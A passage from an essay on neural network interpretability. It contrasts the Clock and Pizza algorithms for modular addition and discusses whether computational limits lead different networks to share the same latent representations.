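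The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm averages their positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice of the circle the point is in. If the numbers are a and b, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give each possible answer c a score of

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

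Both scores are highest for the right answer, but Pizza's also depends on the difference between a and b. On a 12-hour clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, which is in no slice, so Pizza's score is zero for every possible answer. Pizza networks make up for this by combining several circles. One such network was right 32.8% of the time with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

Which algorithm a network learns depends partly on which operations are easy for it. Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can easily compute. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A standard transformer used Clock. Networks in between switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other as their width and attention strength changed.

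The intermediate latents carry different information. Pizza's latent is the average of two points on a circle, which determines both points unless it is the centre, and that can't happen with 59 evenly spaced points. A short calculation therefore gives Clock's latent, the sum of the two angles, from Pizza's. But many pairs of numbers have the same sum, so even an unlimited computer could not recover Pizza's latent from Clock's.

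Later papers treat the difference as less important. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that neurons in both kinds of network respond to regularly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and that the networks combine several spacings to identify the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that there are two distinct kinds and finds equivalent geometry across the networks. Both kinds share the circles and the answer, so whether they count as having the same latents depends on which stage one compares.

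### What a limit on computing predicts

If computational limits shape latents, networks with similar limits should learn similar shortcuts. Their latents may then resemble one another more than they resemble those of an observer with unlimited compute.

The best evidence that shared computational limits lead networks to the same latents comes from Piotrowski and colleagues, who could predict a transformer's approximate beliefs from the process that generated its data and the constraints of attention. Other transformers of the same design should therefore form the same approximation, which an ideal observer would have no reason to use. The Pizza algorithm is also evidence, because the network that used it to avoid multiplication had no working attention.

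The gap between vision and language networks is not evidence about how computational limits affect which latents networks learn, because the two kinds of network receive different information. A high similarity score between two language models is not evidence about this either, because it could come from correlated features or from the architecture.

Shared latents should also change as computing power grows, sometimes abruptly. Adding a second attention head completed the belief states, and with more computing power, networks trained on rule 54 appeared to replace a collection of moving patterns with the rule itself. If one of two similar networks gains enough computing power for such a change before the other, the two should become less alike until the other does too. Huh and colleagues instead expect larger networks to converge as they get closer to the best solution.

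The published trends in similarity can't show which of these predictions is right, because the latents of the compared networks are unknown and a levelling-off could have other causes. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that keeping the vision network fixed can limit the score. A better test would be to train networks of many sizes on one known process, use interventions to find which latent each network relies on, and check whether a fast program can translate between those latents.
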